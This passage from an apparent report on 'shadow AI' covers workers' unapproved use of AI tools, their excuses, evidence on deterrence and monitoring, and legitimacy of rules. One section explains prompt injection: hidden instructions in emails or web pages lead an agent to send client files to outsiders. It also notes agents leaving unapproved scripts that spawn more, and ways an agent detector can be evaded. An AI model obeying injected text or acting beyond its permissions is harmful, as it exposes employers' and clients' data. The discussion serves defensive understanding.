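The security company Netskope can observe some of this directly because its software monitors traffic on its customers' networks. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 found that 47% of the people using generative AI at those companies did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62% over the same period. About 9% used both kinds of account.

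Unlike a single survey, these records show change over time, and they suggest that many workers move to a company account when they get one. But some workers may have had permission to use a personal account, and traffic alone doesn't show whether the employer allowed it. Netskope's customers are also unusual in having bought software to control such use. Like other logs, the records miss what people do on their own phones.

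Netskope's 47% and BlackFog's 49% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The year before, they would have been almost thirty points apart.

### The reasons workers give

Many reports show that shadow AI exists, but a researcher at the security company UpGuard complained after reading dozens of them that few covered the reasons for it. The surveys do contain partial explanations.

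The most obvious reason workers use unapproved AI tools is speed. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unapproved tools are worth the security risks if they help people work faster or meet deadlines, and 71% agreed that the productivity benefits outweigh the potential privacy risks, so the wording alone can move such answers by 11 points. Most people already know what the tools can do for them. Janke reports that 89% of those who use AI in their jobs first used it outside work.

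Many workers also prefer the outside tools. Only 33% of employees in the Cybernews survey said their employer's approved tools fully met their needs. In an IBM-sponsored survey of 1,000 American office workers, described in Lawrence's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, nearly 40% preferred external AI tools for their better features and only 22% relied exclusively on what their employer provided. IBM sells the kind of company AI that Lawrence recommends, so it benefits if readers blame the existing tools. But the complaint is plausible, since the claims handler with the ninety-page file had an approved tool that couldn't do the job.

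Many others don't know what the rule is. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who use AI had used it at work without knowing whether this was allowed. This may have been careless, but it wasn't circumvention. A clear answer from the employer might stop some of them.

Managers often seem to know about unapproved AI use and accept it. Three-quarters of the shadow AI users in the Cybernews survey admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with the tools, and 57% of them said their direct manager knew about and supported their use. In BlackFog's survey, 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was finished on time. A manager's support may amount to an exemption if the manager has the authority to approve the tool. Otherwise, the manager has encouraged a breach and given the worker someone else to blame for it.

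Some of the pressure comes from other workers. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. People who felt more strain at work reported more careless or inappropriate use, with a correlation of 0.31, so the two measures share about 10% of their variation.

#### Which of these reasons are excuses

A few of these answers resemble the neutralization techniques described earlier. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight from the IT department if the company provided no approved option. This is close to the defence of necessity, because it suggests that the lack of an approved option leaves workers no choice. But the question was hypothetical, so people who had a good approved tool or had never broken a rule could also agree. People who agree also may not be excusing anything, since using an AI tool may be acceptable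 where a company has neither provided one nor banned the others.

The 60% who thought the risk worth taking don't fit any technique very well. Denial of injury comes closest, but they accepted that there was a risk and thought the benefit was larger. In terms of the earlier inequality, they reported a high cost of compliance, and there is no sign that an excuse had reduced their guilt. The 21% who expected their employer to ignore unapproved use were describing a low chance of punishment.

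PagerDuty also found that 72% of office professionals believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team in charge of AI did. This belief could support condemnation of the condemners, although some of the 72% are surely right about their own job. None of these surveys reports whether people who held a given belief were more likely to use unapproved tools, and we would need at least that evidence before calling the belief a cause.

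### Tests of excuses and unapproved software

The closest study to such a test predates ChatGPT. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organisations about shadow IT, meaning tools, services and systems that people use at work without the IT department's authorisation. They studied actual use as well as intention.

Employees who used one excuse, the metaphor of the ledger, were more likely both to intend to use unauthorised software and to use it. This excuse is the belief that good conduct earns a person some leeway. Silic and colleagues also examined whether shame linked people's beliefs to their conduct, and found that both excuses and deterrence influenced shame. This fits Sykes and Matza's idea that an excuse works by removing a bad feeling, and it suggests that the threat of punishment may work partly by making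 people feel ashamed.

The result is a little surprising because the ledger excuse came only third in the Finnish survey. The difference may lie in what people were doing. *Justifying Shadow IT Usage* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2015) notes that employees in earlier research also used the ledger excuse to justify browsing the internet privately at work. In Barlow and colleagues' 2013 study of password sharing, the ledger had no significant effect, but the defence of necessity did. People may feel they have earned a favourite app, which is a bit like a perk, whereas sharing a password is usually a favour to a colleague who needs something now.

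If that explanation is right, employees' excuses for using shadow AI could depend on the task. An analyst who uses a forbidden chatbot to polish her emails might think she has earned it, while the claims handler would more likely say it was necessary. This is a guess, because the four organisations' employees were describing software that mostly stored or sent information. Employees might offer other excuses, or none, for using a tool that does part of their work.

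Researchers have barely begun to test directly how people excuse their use of unapproved AI tools. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, on people who break the rules for their employer's benefit. Huang expects them to feel proud and guilty at once. The experiment would be a good test of the appeal to higher loyalties. In 2015, Haag and Eckhardt proposed a laboratory experiment that would record which software people actually used. They predicted that excuses would matter less where the rules named the forbidden systems, because vague rules leave more room for interpretation. Researchers could run the same experiment with a chatbot.

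*Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 340 full-time employees. It found that poor company AI made people more frustrated with the tools they had but less afraid of missing out on AI, and that these two feelings had different effects on unapproved use. People may be less afraid of missing out when their colleagues also have bad tools, because they don't feel they are falling behind. If so, giving a few teams excellent tools could make everyone else more anxious to find their own. The influence could also run the other way, since frequent users of outside tools may judge the company's version more harshly by comparison.

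### Executives and senior managers

In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used shadow AI, compared with 59% of all respondents. The sample of about a thousand employees probably included few executives, so the 93% figure is less precise than the overall one. Senior people also have more freedom to choose their tools. A chief executive who subscribes to a chatbot without asking the IT department may be using a tool that nobody has formally approved but that they have the authority to approve.

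Other surveys show a similar but less dramatic pattern. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents, but only 37% of administrative staff. This difference in attitude doesn't establish who broke more rules. The Melbourne study offers more direct evidence. High earners were more likely than others to break AI policies, even after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often they used AI. The researchers suggest that seniority or a better understanding of AI may make people feel entitled to decide for themselves.

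However, income accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Employees under 35 also reported more careless or inappropriate use than older ones, though few of them hold senior positions. So did people with AI training, at 63% compared with 46% of those without it. Confidence with the tools might explain all three patterns better than rank does.

Junior staff notice, or think they notice, what their leaders do. Janke reports that 81% of office professionals believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Even among senior leaders, 78% believed this.

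A US government case shows how hard it can be to categorize a senior person's conduct. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had uploaded agency contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated security warnings. The agency's parent department, Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it soon after he arrived.

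The agency replied that he had permission, with departmental controls in place, and that his use was short and limited. If so, his use of ChatGPT was an authorised exemption, not shadow AI. The uploads could still have broken a rule if the permission didn't cover documents of that kind, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether it did. Some of the officials who spoke anonymously to Politico clearly thought he had abused the exception. An employee who couldn't open ChatGPT that summer could easily have cited his conduct to excuse breaking the rules, a rationalisation known as "condemning the condemners".

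### How much harm it does

Many workers admit to putting sensitive information into public AI tools. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees who use AI had uploaded company information such as financial, sales or customer data at least once. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% had entered customer data. In BlackFog's survey, 33% had shared research or data sets with unapproved tools, and 27% had shared employee data such as names, pay or performance.

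These are exposures, which are much easier to count than damage. Once a file is on an AI company's servers, the employer has to rely on that company to protect it and not to use it in unwanted ways. Usually there is no visible consequence. But if an insurer promised a client confidentiality, the upload itself may harm the client, and it may break privacy law even if nobody else reads the file.

In 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). No public evidence shows that a competitor obtained the code. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues likewise heard of no major incident. Either such harm is rare, or it is hard to trace back to a chatbot.

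Mistakes are another possible harm. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but that includes people using approved tools, so it doesn't show that unapproved ones are worse. An outside tool may well be more accurate than the employer's. The danger is that a colleague who doesn't know AI wrote a document may not think to check it for the errors AI tends to make.

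#### IBM's $670,000

The most quoted estimate of harm is an additional $670,000 per breach, from IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches, but sources define it in two incompatible ways. Journal of Accountancy describes it as the additional average cost of a breach caused by shadow AI compared with one caused by approved AI. Canale and Soulis describe it as the additional cost per breach at organisations with high levels of shadow AI. IBM's announcement supports the second definition, which includes breaches unrelated to AI, such as a stolen password at a company where many people used chatbots.

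That makes it a comparison between two groups of companies, which probably differ in other ways. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates or to notice an intruder. Here is an invented example. Suppose that a breach costs a well-run company $4 million and a badly run one $5 million, and that shadow AI makes no difference to either. There are equal numbers of both, and shadow AI is common at 80% of the badly run companies and 20% of the well-run ones. The average breach then costs

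0.8 × $5m + 0.2 × $4m = $4.8m

at companies where shadow AI is common, and

0.2 × $5m + 0.8 × $4m = $4.2m

at the others. The difference is $600,000, and shadow AI caused none of it.

The true effect could also be larger than IBM's figure. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its comparison leaves out any effect of shadow AI on the likelihood of a breach. One in five of these organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI, but this doesn't mean that one in five of all companies has had one. A better estimate would also need data from companies without breaches. Ideally, a large company would introduce approved tools in some randomly chosen offices before others and compare the results.

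### When the unapproved tool can act

A worker who uses a chatbot chooses what to paste into it and what to do with the answer. An agent can open files, run commands and send messages without the worker choosing each step. Suppose the claims handler installs one on his work laptop and asks it to clear his backlog. Canale and Soulis point out that agents act with their user's permissions, so this one could expose everything he has access to, including every client file he can open, whereas he exposed only one file with the chatbot. The possible exposure is larger for workers with more access, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that administrators with elevated permissions were among the users of unapproved AI.

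Outsiders can also exploit an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page, which the agent may follow when it reads the text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent used by a worker who means no harm could still send client files to a thief. This weakens the otherwise useful distinction between hurried and hostile insiders, because a company can no longer infer much from the worker's intentions about what a breach could lead to.

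What happens afterwards is different too. A chatbot conversation ends, but an agent can leave behind scripts, scheduled tasks and connections to other software, none of which anyone has approved. Some of these may themselves run agents that build more. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved technology will grow exponentially if such creations multiply faster than the organisation removes them. In a simplified version of their argument, a company starts with 100 of them, each leads to 0.2 new ones a month, and the company removes 10% a month. After a year it has

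100 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.1)¹² ≈ 314

If it removes 30% a month instead, it has about 28 left. The numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their own model as an argument, not a measurement. Growth would slow anyway once people had automated the tasks they cared about. Still, the removal rate matters a lot in this model, and a company can deliberately remove only what it has found.

It is unclear how many workers already connect AI to other tools without approval. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 software developers' machines, about half of which had at least one program for making such connections. Developers are not typical workers, though, and their employers may have approved many of those programs. BlackFog found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. This is slightly more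 than the 49% who used unapproved tools, so some people must have made unapproved connections with approved AI. The leaders of the Australian infrastructure operators, interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026, reported no agents among the shadow AI they knew of, but they may not have known of all of it.

Agents also make it harder to decide who broke a rule. Suppose an engineer tells an approved coding agent to fix a bug, and it installs an unapproved program to do so. If she doesn't know about the installation, she hasn't circumvented the rule. If she has seen the agent do this before and lets it continue, she is probably circumventing the rule herself. A company that investigates later may find only a record that someone installed the program from her account.

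## Detection and punishment as deterrents

A company that finds its staff breaking rules on purpose usually watches them more closely and threatens to punish them. This approach, deterrence, relies on people expecting punishment to be certain, severe and swift. In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that a mild but certain punishment deters people more than a severe one they hope to escape. Research on crime has largely supported him. The evidence on workplace rules is thinner and comes mostly from surveys that ask people what they intend to do.

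### Certainty, severity and speed

The engineer shipped her unreviewed change because her excuse had lowered the right side of the inequality to 30, including 10 for the punishment she expected, while waiting would have cost her 40. Suppose the lab now triples her perceived chance of getting caught, from 0.05 to 0.15. The right side becomes

0.15 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 50

and she waits, even though she still believes the excuse. Tripling the penalty from 200 to 600 gives the same total, because 0.05 × 600 is also 30.

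In practice, people don't seem to treat the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on crime in 2013 and concluded that certainty of getting caught deters far more than harsher punishment. In Florida, offenders face much longer sentences from their 18th birthday, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending barely dropped at that age. Sending more police to the places with the most crime does usually reduce it. Some of that reduction has little to do with later punishment, since few people will break into a car in front of a police officer. Part of the evidence for certainty is therefore evidence for making a breach impossible. The nearest equivalent at a lab is software that blocks the release of unreviewed changes.

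Harsher penalties may deter less than hoped, partly because managers dislike imposing them. The engineer's 0.05 is the chance that somebody notices the breach multiplied by the chance that this person then acts, say 0.1 and 0.5. If the lab raises the penalty to 600 and managers respond by imposing it only one time in six, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 1/6 × 600 = 10, the same as before.

Experience can also weaken a threat. Suppose the engineer holds her initial estimate of 1 in 20 as firmly as if she had seen 20 breaches and one had been punished. She then ships forty unreviewed changes without consequences. Her estimate falls to 1 in 60, and the expected punishment falls from 10 to about 3. Tripling the penalty would only bring it back to 10. In terms of deterrence, normalization of deviance might be this kind of decline in expected punishment.

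The evidence on speed is the weakest of the three. In a Hawaii program, people on probation went to jail for a few days soon after each failed or missed drug test. They did much better than other probationers in the first trial, but a later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no overall improvement in rearrests. Some criminologists also think that waiting for a punishment can be as unpleasant as the punishment itself. The better argument for speed in an office is that an engineer who hears about her first unreviewed change the next morning has had little time to ship more.

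### What employees say about punishment

Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 studies totaling 10,547 observations. They calculated how strongly compliance correlated with each feature of the punishment people expected, after correcting for the unreliability of questionnaires.

| What employees expected | Studies | Correlation with compliance | 95% confidence interval |
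|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of formal punishment | 33 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Severity of formal punishment | 28 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Certainty of informal punishment | 4 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Severity of informal punishment | 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Speed of punishment | 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

Certainty has a slightly stronger correlation than severity, but the intervals overlap so much that the table alone is weak evidence of a difference. The gap is wider for breaches without a malicious motive, where the correlation was 0.36 for certainty and 0.24 for severity, or 13% and 6% of the variation. For malicious or partly malicious breaches, the correlation for severity rose to 0.40. Harsh penalties may therefore deter a thief more than a hurried engineer, who may not be thinking about penalties at all.

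The comparison between severity and certainty is imprecise because one of the example questions Trang and Brendel give for severity asks whether the employee would probably be sanctioned, which is a question about certainty. The correlation between certainty and compliance also varied by culture. It was 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China and Indonesia, and 0.29 in countries where they accept it less readily, such as the United States and Finland.

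A second meta-analysis, *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017), compares punishment with other influences on compliance. It sorted 105 variables from 25 studies into 17 categories and found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs mattered most, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. The same team later published a larger version. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, lists that version's effect sizes for the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment as between 0.30 and 0.50, conventionally a medium effect. Punishment can therefore have a moderate correlation with compliance and still rank low, because other factors have stronger ones. But the comparison favors some of the top-ranked factors, since an employee's attitude to following the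 policy is close to their intention to follow it.

Neither ranking shows what would happen if a company raised its penalties. Trang and Brendel excluded effects from experiments that varied the punishment and kept only correlations. Careful employees may know the penalties because they read the policy, in which case their knowledge results from their compliance. The pooled correlations also don't adjust for other differences between respondents. In Siponen and Vance's Finnish survey, the correlation for formal sanctions was close to the pooled one, but the effect disappeared once the model included excuses.

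Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between studies that used invented scenarios and studies that asked people about their own conduct, and concluded that both designs serve equally well. But almost all of the studies in the second group also relied on self-reports, so the two sets of results could agree and both be wrong.

Evidence from interventions gives less support to punishment. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour, many of them about health or the environment. Of eight ways to change people's social or material circumstances, legal and administrative sanctions had the smallest effect, while monitors and reminders ranked in the middle. These monitors track a person's behaviour and prompt them to act, which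 differs from a security team reading logs. Albarracín and colleagues also warn against choosing an intervention based on correlations, because some of the correlations between knowledge and behaviour were larger than the effect of any programme that taught people more.

### What people did when someone was watching

Of the 53 publications in the table, 52 are primary, and 49 of those relied entirely on self-reports. Only one examined whether the effect of deterrence lasted. Few studies observed conduct, so each deserves more weight than another survey would.

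*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre whom a monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. The hospital emailed 219 of them that same night to say that the system had identified them, that there was no known work reason for the access, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. During the seven months, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

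The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so actual punishment doesn't explain the difference. The email probably pushed p in the inequality close to 1, because the recipients now knew that somebody could see them. It may also have taught some of them the rule. Staff needed written authorisation to open even a relative's record, and an employee who hadn't realised this had made a mistake that a reminder would correct without any deterrence.

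The paper's title describes the trial as nonrandomised, but the text describes the hospital as selecting the recipients at random. The methods section includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that evidently belongs to a different study. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this easily explains a difference as large as that between 2% and 40%, but another hospital should repeat the trial.

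It is also less clear how far the result applies to people with work to finish. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat breaches involved the same patient as the first one, which suggests that many of these people were following someone they knew. If they stopped, they would be left with some curiosity or worry, whereas the claims handler would miss his deadline. Everyone in the trial had also already broken the rule once, so the result is about what criminologists call specific deterrence, the effect on a person who has been caught. It doesn't show whether the emails discouraged anyone else from starting, which would be general deterrence. The one study in the table that followed effects over time, by Hensel and Kacprzak in 2021, found that punishing people for personal internet use at work also changed the behaviour of unpunished colleagues. The change lasted for the remaining three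 months of data, although there was no control group.

Monitoring can also lose its effect. Staats, Dai and colleagues, in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), studied hand hygiene in 71 units of 42 hospitals, where staff typically clean their hands less than half as often as they should. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded each use of a sanitiser dispenser. The units started monitoring at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends.

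UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose sharply when monitoring began but did not change among staff without badges. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before monitoring. If the decline had continued at the same rate, it would have taken ten years to erase the gain.

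When the hospitals stopped monitoring individuals in nine units, hand hygiene there fell below where it had been before the badges were introduced. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that fear of penalties may have replaced the caregivers' own motivation, an effect economists call crowding out, so that neither was left once the monitoring ended. But Dai acknowledged, in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, that the team had no data on the psychology. The nine units also weren't a random sample, so the drop may instead reflect managers who gave up on hand hygiene as well as monitoring.

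Staats and colleagues found that the badges helped more in units that already had good hand hygiene. If the badges worked simply by frightening careless people, they should have helped most in the units with the worst hand hygiene, which had the most room to improve. The conference version of the research describes the units that gained more as having stronger social norms. Being seen to skip a wash may have been more embarrassing there. Monitoring seems to work better when it supports an existing norm than when it has to replace a missing one.

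In *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023) studied office workers at a company before and after it began monitoring internet use. Employees at first spent less time online for private purposes because they worried about punishment and their privacy, but this effect was gone four months later. The monitoring also made employees less willing to help the organisation in ways that nobody required of them, and that effect remained.

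### How punishment backfires

A penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose until it was about twice as common as before. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness stayed high.

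Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the extra time as something they had paid for. In the inequality, this would be a penalty that lowers m. The engineer with no excuse waited for her review because the right side came to 60 and waiting cost only 40. Suppose the lab replaces its vague threat of discipline with a charge of 15 to her team's budget for every unreviewed change. If she comes to see the charge as the price of skipping a review and feels no guilt about paying it, the right side falls to 15 and she ships without review, even though the charge is certain and immediate.

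Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation is that parents hadn't known what the centre might do to someone who was always late, and learned from the small fine that the penalty was mild. A company that publishes a mild penalty for using unapproved AI could reassure its staff in the same way. Neither explanation applies if the penalty could be dismissal, because staff wouldn't see that as a fee.

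Harsh penalties can cause resentment instead of compliance. In a 2010 survey by Li and colleagues, listed in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, the threat of severe sanctions was associated with better compliance only among employees who saw very little wrong with misusing the internet. Among those who disapproved of it, employees who expected harsher sanctions intended to comply less, perhaps because they felt insulted. Another survey listed there, by Posey and colleagues, linked computer monitoring to more computer abuse by insiders, though companies with more abuse also have more reason to monitor.

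People can also respond to a threat by hiding what they do. Suppose the engineer can disguise an unreviewed change by bundling it with one that somebody did review, at a cost of 5 in effort. The lab has raised her chance of getting caught to 0.15, but the disguise brings it back to 0.05. The right side is then

0.05 × 200 + 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 35

which is below 40, so she ships again. Hiding pays whenever the fall in the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the effort. A larger penalty therefore makes concealment more worthwhile. At a penalty of 600, she would gain from spending anything up to 60 on the disguise.

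Threatening punishment can leave a lab worse off than threatening nothing, because a shortcut taken openly can be found and checked later, while a disguised one stays in the model. The threat can also lead people to hide mistakes. An employee who expects to be fired for pasting a client's file into the wrong tool has good reason to keep quiet during the hours when the company could still act.

### Bans on AI tools

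In May 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools from its devices and internal networks, and tried to deter violations by warning that breaches of its security rules could lead to dismissal. Six months later it unveiled its own model, Gauss, partly for employees' use. Samsung has never published how many people kept using outside tools in the meantime, so the case offers little evidence about whether such deterrence works.

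Better evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose quickly. Unlike employees, who might be punished for getting around a block, these people faced no penalty, but they also had no employer's deadline to meet.

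The evidence on workplaces is mostly indirect. Gillespie and colleagues report that rule-breaking was most common where employers had banned generative AI, but under a ban any use counts as rule-breaking. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves a company with nearly as much risk as its ordinary controls do. The results of such a model depend on how many people its makers assume will disobey. In Silic and colleagues' survey on unauthorised software, neither formal punishment nor colleagues' disapproval nor shame reduced people's intention to use it.

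Those employees may not have expected any consequences. A 2021 survey by a different Li et al., also in the table of 53, found that sanctions made almost no difference to personal internet use at work, and suggested that people didn't expect serious punishment for something so common. The use of unapproved AI is now about as common. If a company bans chatbots but knows that a third of its office staff use them, the staff know it can't dismiss them all.

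Enforcing a ban with technical blocks raises the effort of breaking the rule as well as the risk. Early blocking may be why one Australian infrastructure operator reported no shadow AI. But a block on the office network doesn't stop employees from using their phones. The claims handler could photograph his ninety pages and upload them from the car park, which would take longer and leave the insurer with no record.

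Asking employees to confirm that they want to visit a site may reduce misuse more than blocking the site. A 2015 study by Glassman and colleagues used a company's records to compare three parts of an internet filter: one blocked sites, one limited time, and one made employees confirm that they wanted to continue. The confirmation reduced personal browsing the most. It costs little, interrupts a habit at the right moment, and reminds people that someone may be looking.

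### What a detector of AI agents catches

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans a company's Windows laptops every hour for AI agents. If it finds an unapproved one, it opens a window that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which returns after every scan until the agent is gone. The program never blocks anything and doesn't read prompts or files. Canale and Soulis expect that most users mean well and may not know that a policy exists.

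Agents are hard to recognise because they behave like ordinary programming tools, which also connect to the internet and run commands. In the tests, two simple rules based on such behaviour each flagged 4 of 9 harmless programs. Agent Detector also checks which service a program connects to. It flagged none of the harmless programs, and it caught all 12 test agents in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

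These scores overstate the detector's accuracy, as its makers point out. They tested artificial agents on one laptop, scanned within seconds of starting each agent, and had corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier results. They also tested only nine harmless programs, and a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still pass all nine about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

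The detector's biggest weakness is timing. For several providers, including OpenAI, it can identify a connection only while Windows stores the name that belongs to the address, which is between one and five minutes. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open. Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts and caught it 15 times. If each hourly scan has the same chance, the detector has about a 61% chance of catching someone who uses such an agent for two hours, and about 90% for five hours. It would therefore catch regular users much more reliably than occasional ones, which is probably better than the reverse, although an occasional user can still leak a file.

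The program also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar web address. It doesn't look for chatbots in a browser, so it would have missed the claims handler. A skilled user with administrator rights could defeat it. No one yet knows whether the window changes what people do. The hospital emails are encouraging, but they arrived only once, and people may learn to dismiss an hourly notice without reading it.

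The law also limits how far an employer can raise the chance of detection. In France, companies with at least fifty employees must consult the works council before introducing monitoring, and the data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive.

### Penalties inside AI labs

Punishment works well for some lab rules. A rule against copying model weights is clear, nobody breaks it by accident, and the people most likely to break it may be the malicious insiders for whom the severity of punishment seems to matter. Most of the breaches this report covers are harder to punish.

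Punishment can't deter people from a breach they don't recognise as one, and many safety rules leave room for judgement. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that a hacking test could continue, no published rule covered agents that were passing messages to each other. If a lab punished such advice afterwards, its staff would learn to stop tests at every alarm or to avoid being on call. Even a rule that sounds clear can be open to dispute. A researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 disputed that he had leaked anything.

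When breaches are rare, most alarms about them will be false. Suppose staff open files containing model weights 10,000 times a year, and 10 of those uses are improper. A monitoring system catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the legitimate uses, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 flags, about 8%, are correct. The lab can reasonably ask for an explanation each time, but if it treats a flag as proof, it will mostly punish people who did nothing wrong.

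Lab staff may also be unusually hard to deter. In a 2009 study by D'Arcy and Hovav, listed in the table of 53, monitoring had less influence on employees who were good with computers and on those who often worked away from the office. Dismissal is usually the worst penalty a lab can impose on someone who hasn't broken the law, and a well-known researcher may have an offer from a competitor within days. The penalty for skipping a test is also the same whether the test might have caught a typing error or a dangerous model.

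For frequent, clearly recorded breaches such as unreviewed changes, a lab could copy the hospital by sending a short message the next morning to anyone whose change went out without a review, asking them to get one that day. This response is certain and fast, and mild enough that managers won't be reluctant to use it and staff won't go to much trouble to hide breaches. To test whether it works, the lab could at first message only a random half of these people and have reviewers check the other half's changes without notifying the people who made them. It should then keep counting unreviewed changes for at least two years, since the benefits of hand-hygiene monitoring took that long to start fading.

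Detection and punishment are weak deterrents when the offender is senior. The perceived chance of punishment depends on somebody noticing a breach and being willing to act on it. If an executive orders a team to skip a test, the people who notice are the executive's subordinates, and the chance that they will act may be close to zero. Better monitoring and harsher penalties would then make little difference, because the breach would still probably go unpunished.

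## Whether staff see the rules as legitimate

Punishment only deters people who expect to be caught, yet many people follow rules when nobody is watching, as a driver may when waiting at a red light on an empty road. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people do this largely because they believe the rule and the authority behind it deserve to be obeyed, a belief he calls legitimacy. He developed the idea in the 1980s by interviewing Chicago residents about the law and the police, and later applied it to employees.

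### Tyler's theory

*Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) compares two ways of getting employees to follow rules. In the command-and-control approach, the company watches employees and rewards or punishes what they do. In the self-regulatory approach, employees follow rules because they feel they should. They can feel this way because they believe the company is entitled to have its rules obeyed (legitimacy) or because they believe the rules agree with their own moral values. Someone can hold either belief without the other. For example, an engineer may see no point in a review but accept the security team's right to require it, or she may resent the security team but think that nobody should change a safety filter alone.

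Tyler also distinguishes compliance, meaning how often people follow rules in general, from voluntary deference, which is following them even when nobody would find out if they didn't. A lab depends on deference more than is apparent from its logs. If a reviewer approves the engineer's change without reading it, the review is worthless, but the logs still show that the rule was followed.

According to Tyler, both beliefs come mainly from procedural justice, which is how fair employees think a company is in making and applying its rules. Employees notice whether they had a say, whether the rules are the same for everyone, and whether anyone explained the decision. If the security team refuses the engineer's request for an exemption, she is more likely to accept the decision when the team listened to her reasons and had refused a more senior colleague the month before.

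In the earlier inequality, legitimacy raises m, the moral cost of breaking the rule. Suppose the lab asks its engineers to help rewrite the review rule, explains what the reviews have caught, and stops exempting executives' favourite projects. If this raises the engineer's m from 50 to 90, the right side rises from 30 to

0.05 × 200 + 0.4 × 90 = 46

which exceeds the 40 she would lose by waiting, so she waits. Her excuse still removes 60% of the moral cost, but it would now have to remove more than two-thirds.

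But if she is certain nobody will notice, the right side falls to 36 and she ships. Legitimacy alone would stop her only if it also weakened the excuse. For example, if the excuse removed only half the moral cost, the right side would be 45 even with no threat of punishment.

Tyler warns that employees can take surveillance as a sign that the company distrusts them, which makes them less committed to it. When the engineer has her excuse, tripling her chance of getting caught adds 20 to the right side. But if she resents the monitoring so much that m falls from 90 to 40, the right side drops by the same 20, and the monitoring the lab paid for has no net effect.

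### What surveys of employees found

Tyler and Steven Blader tested the theory in two studies published in 2005, which they also described in an article for NYU Stern. The first was a confidential survey of 540 people in one division of a multinational bank, who had worked there for an average of 13 years. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*, the second covered 4,430 employees of many American organisations and 831 supervisors, who rated how well their staff followed rules.

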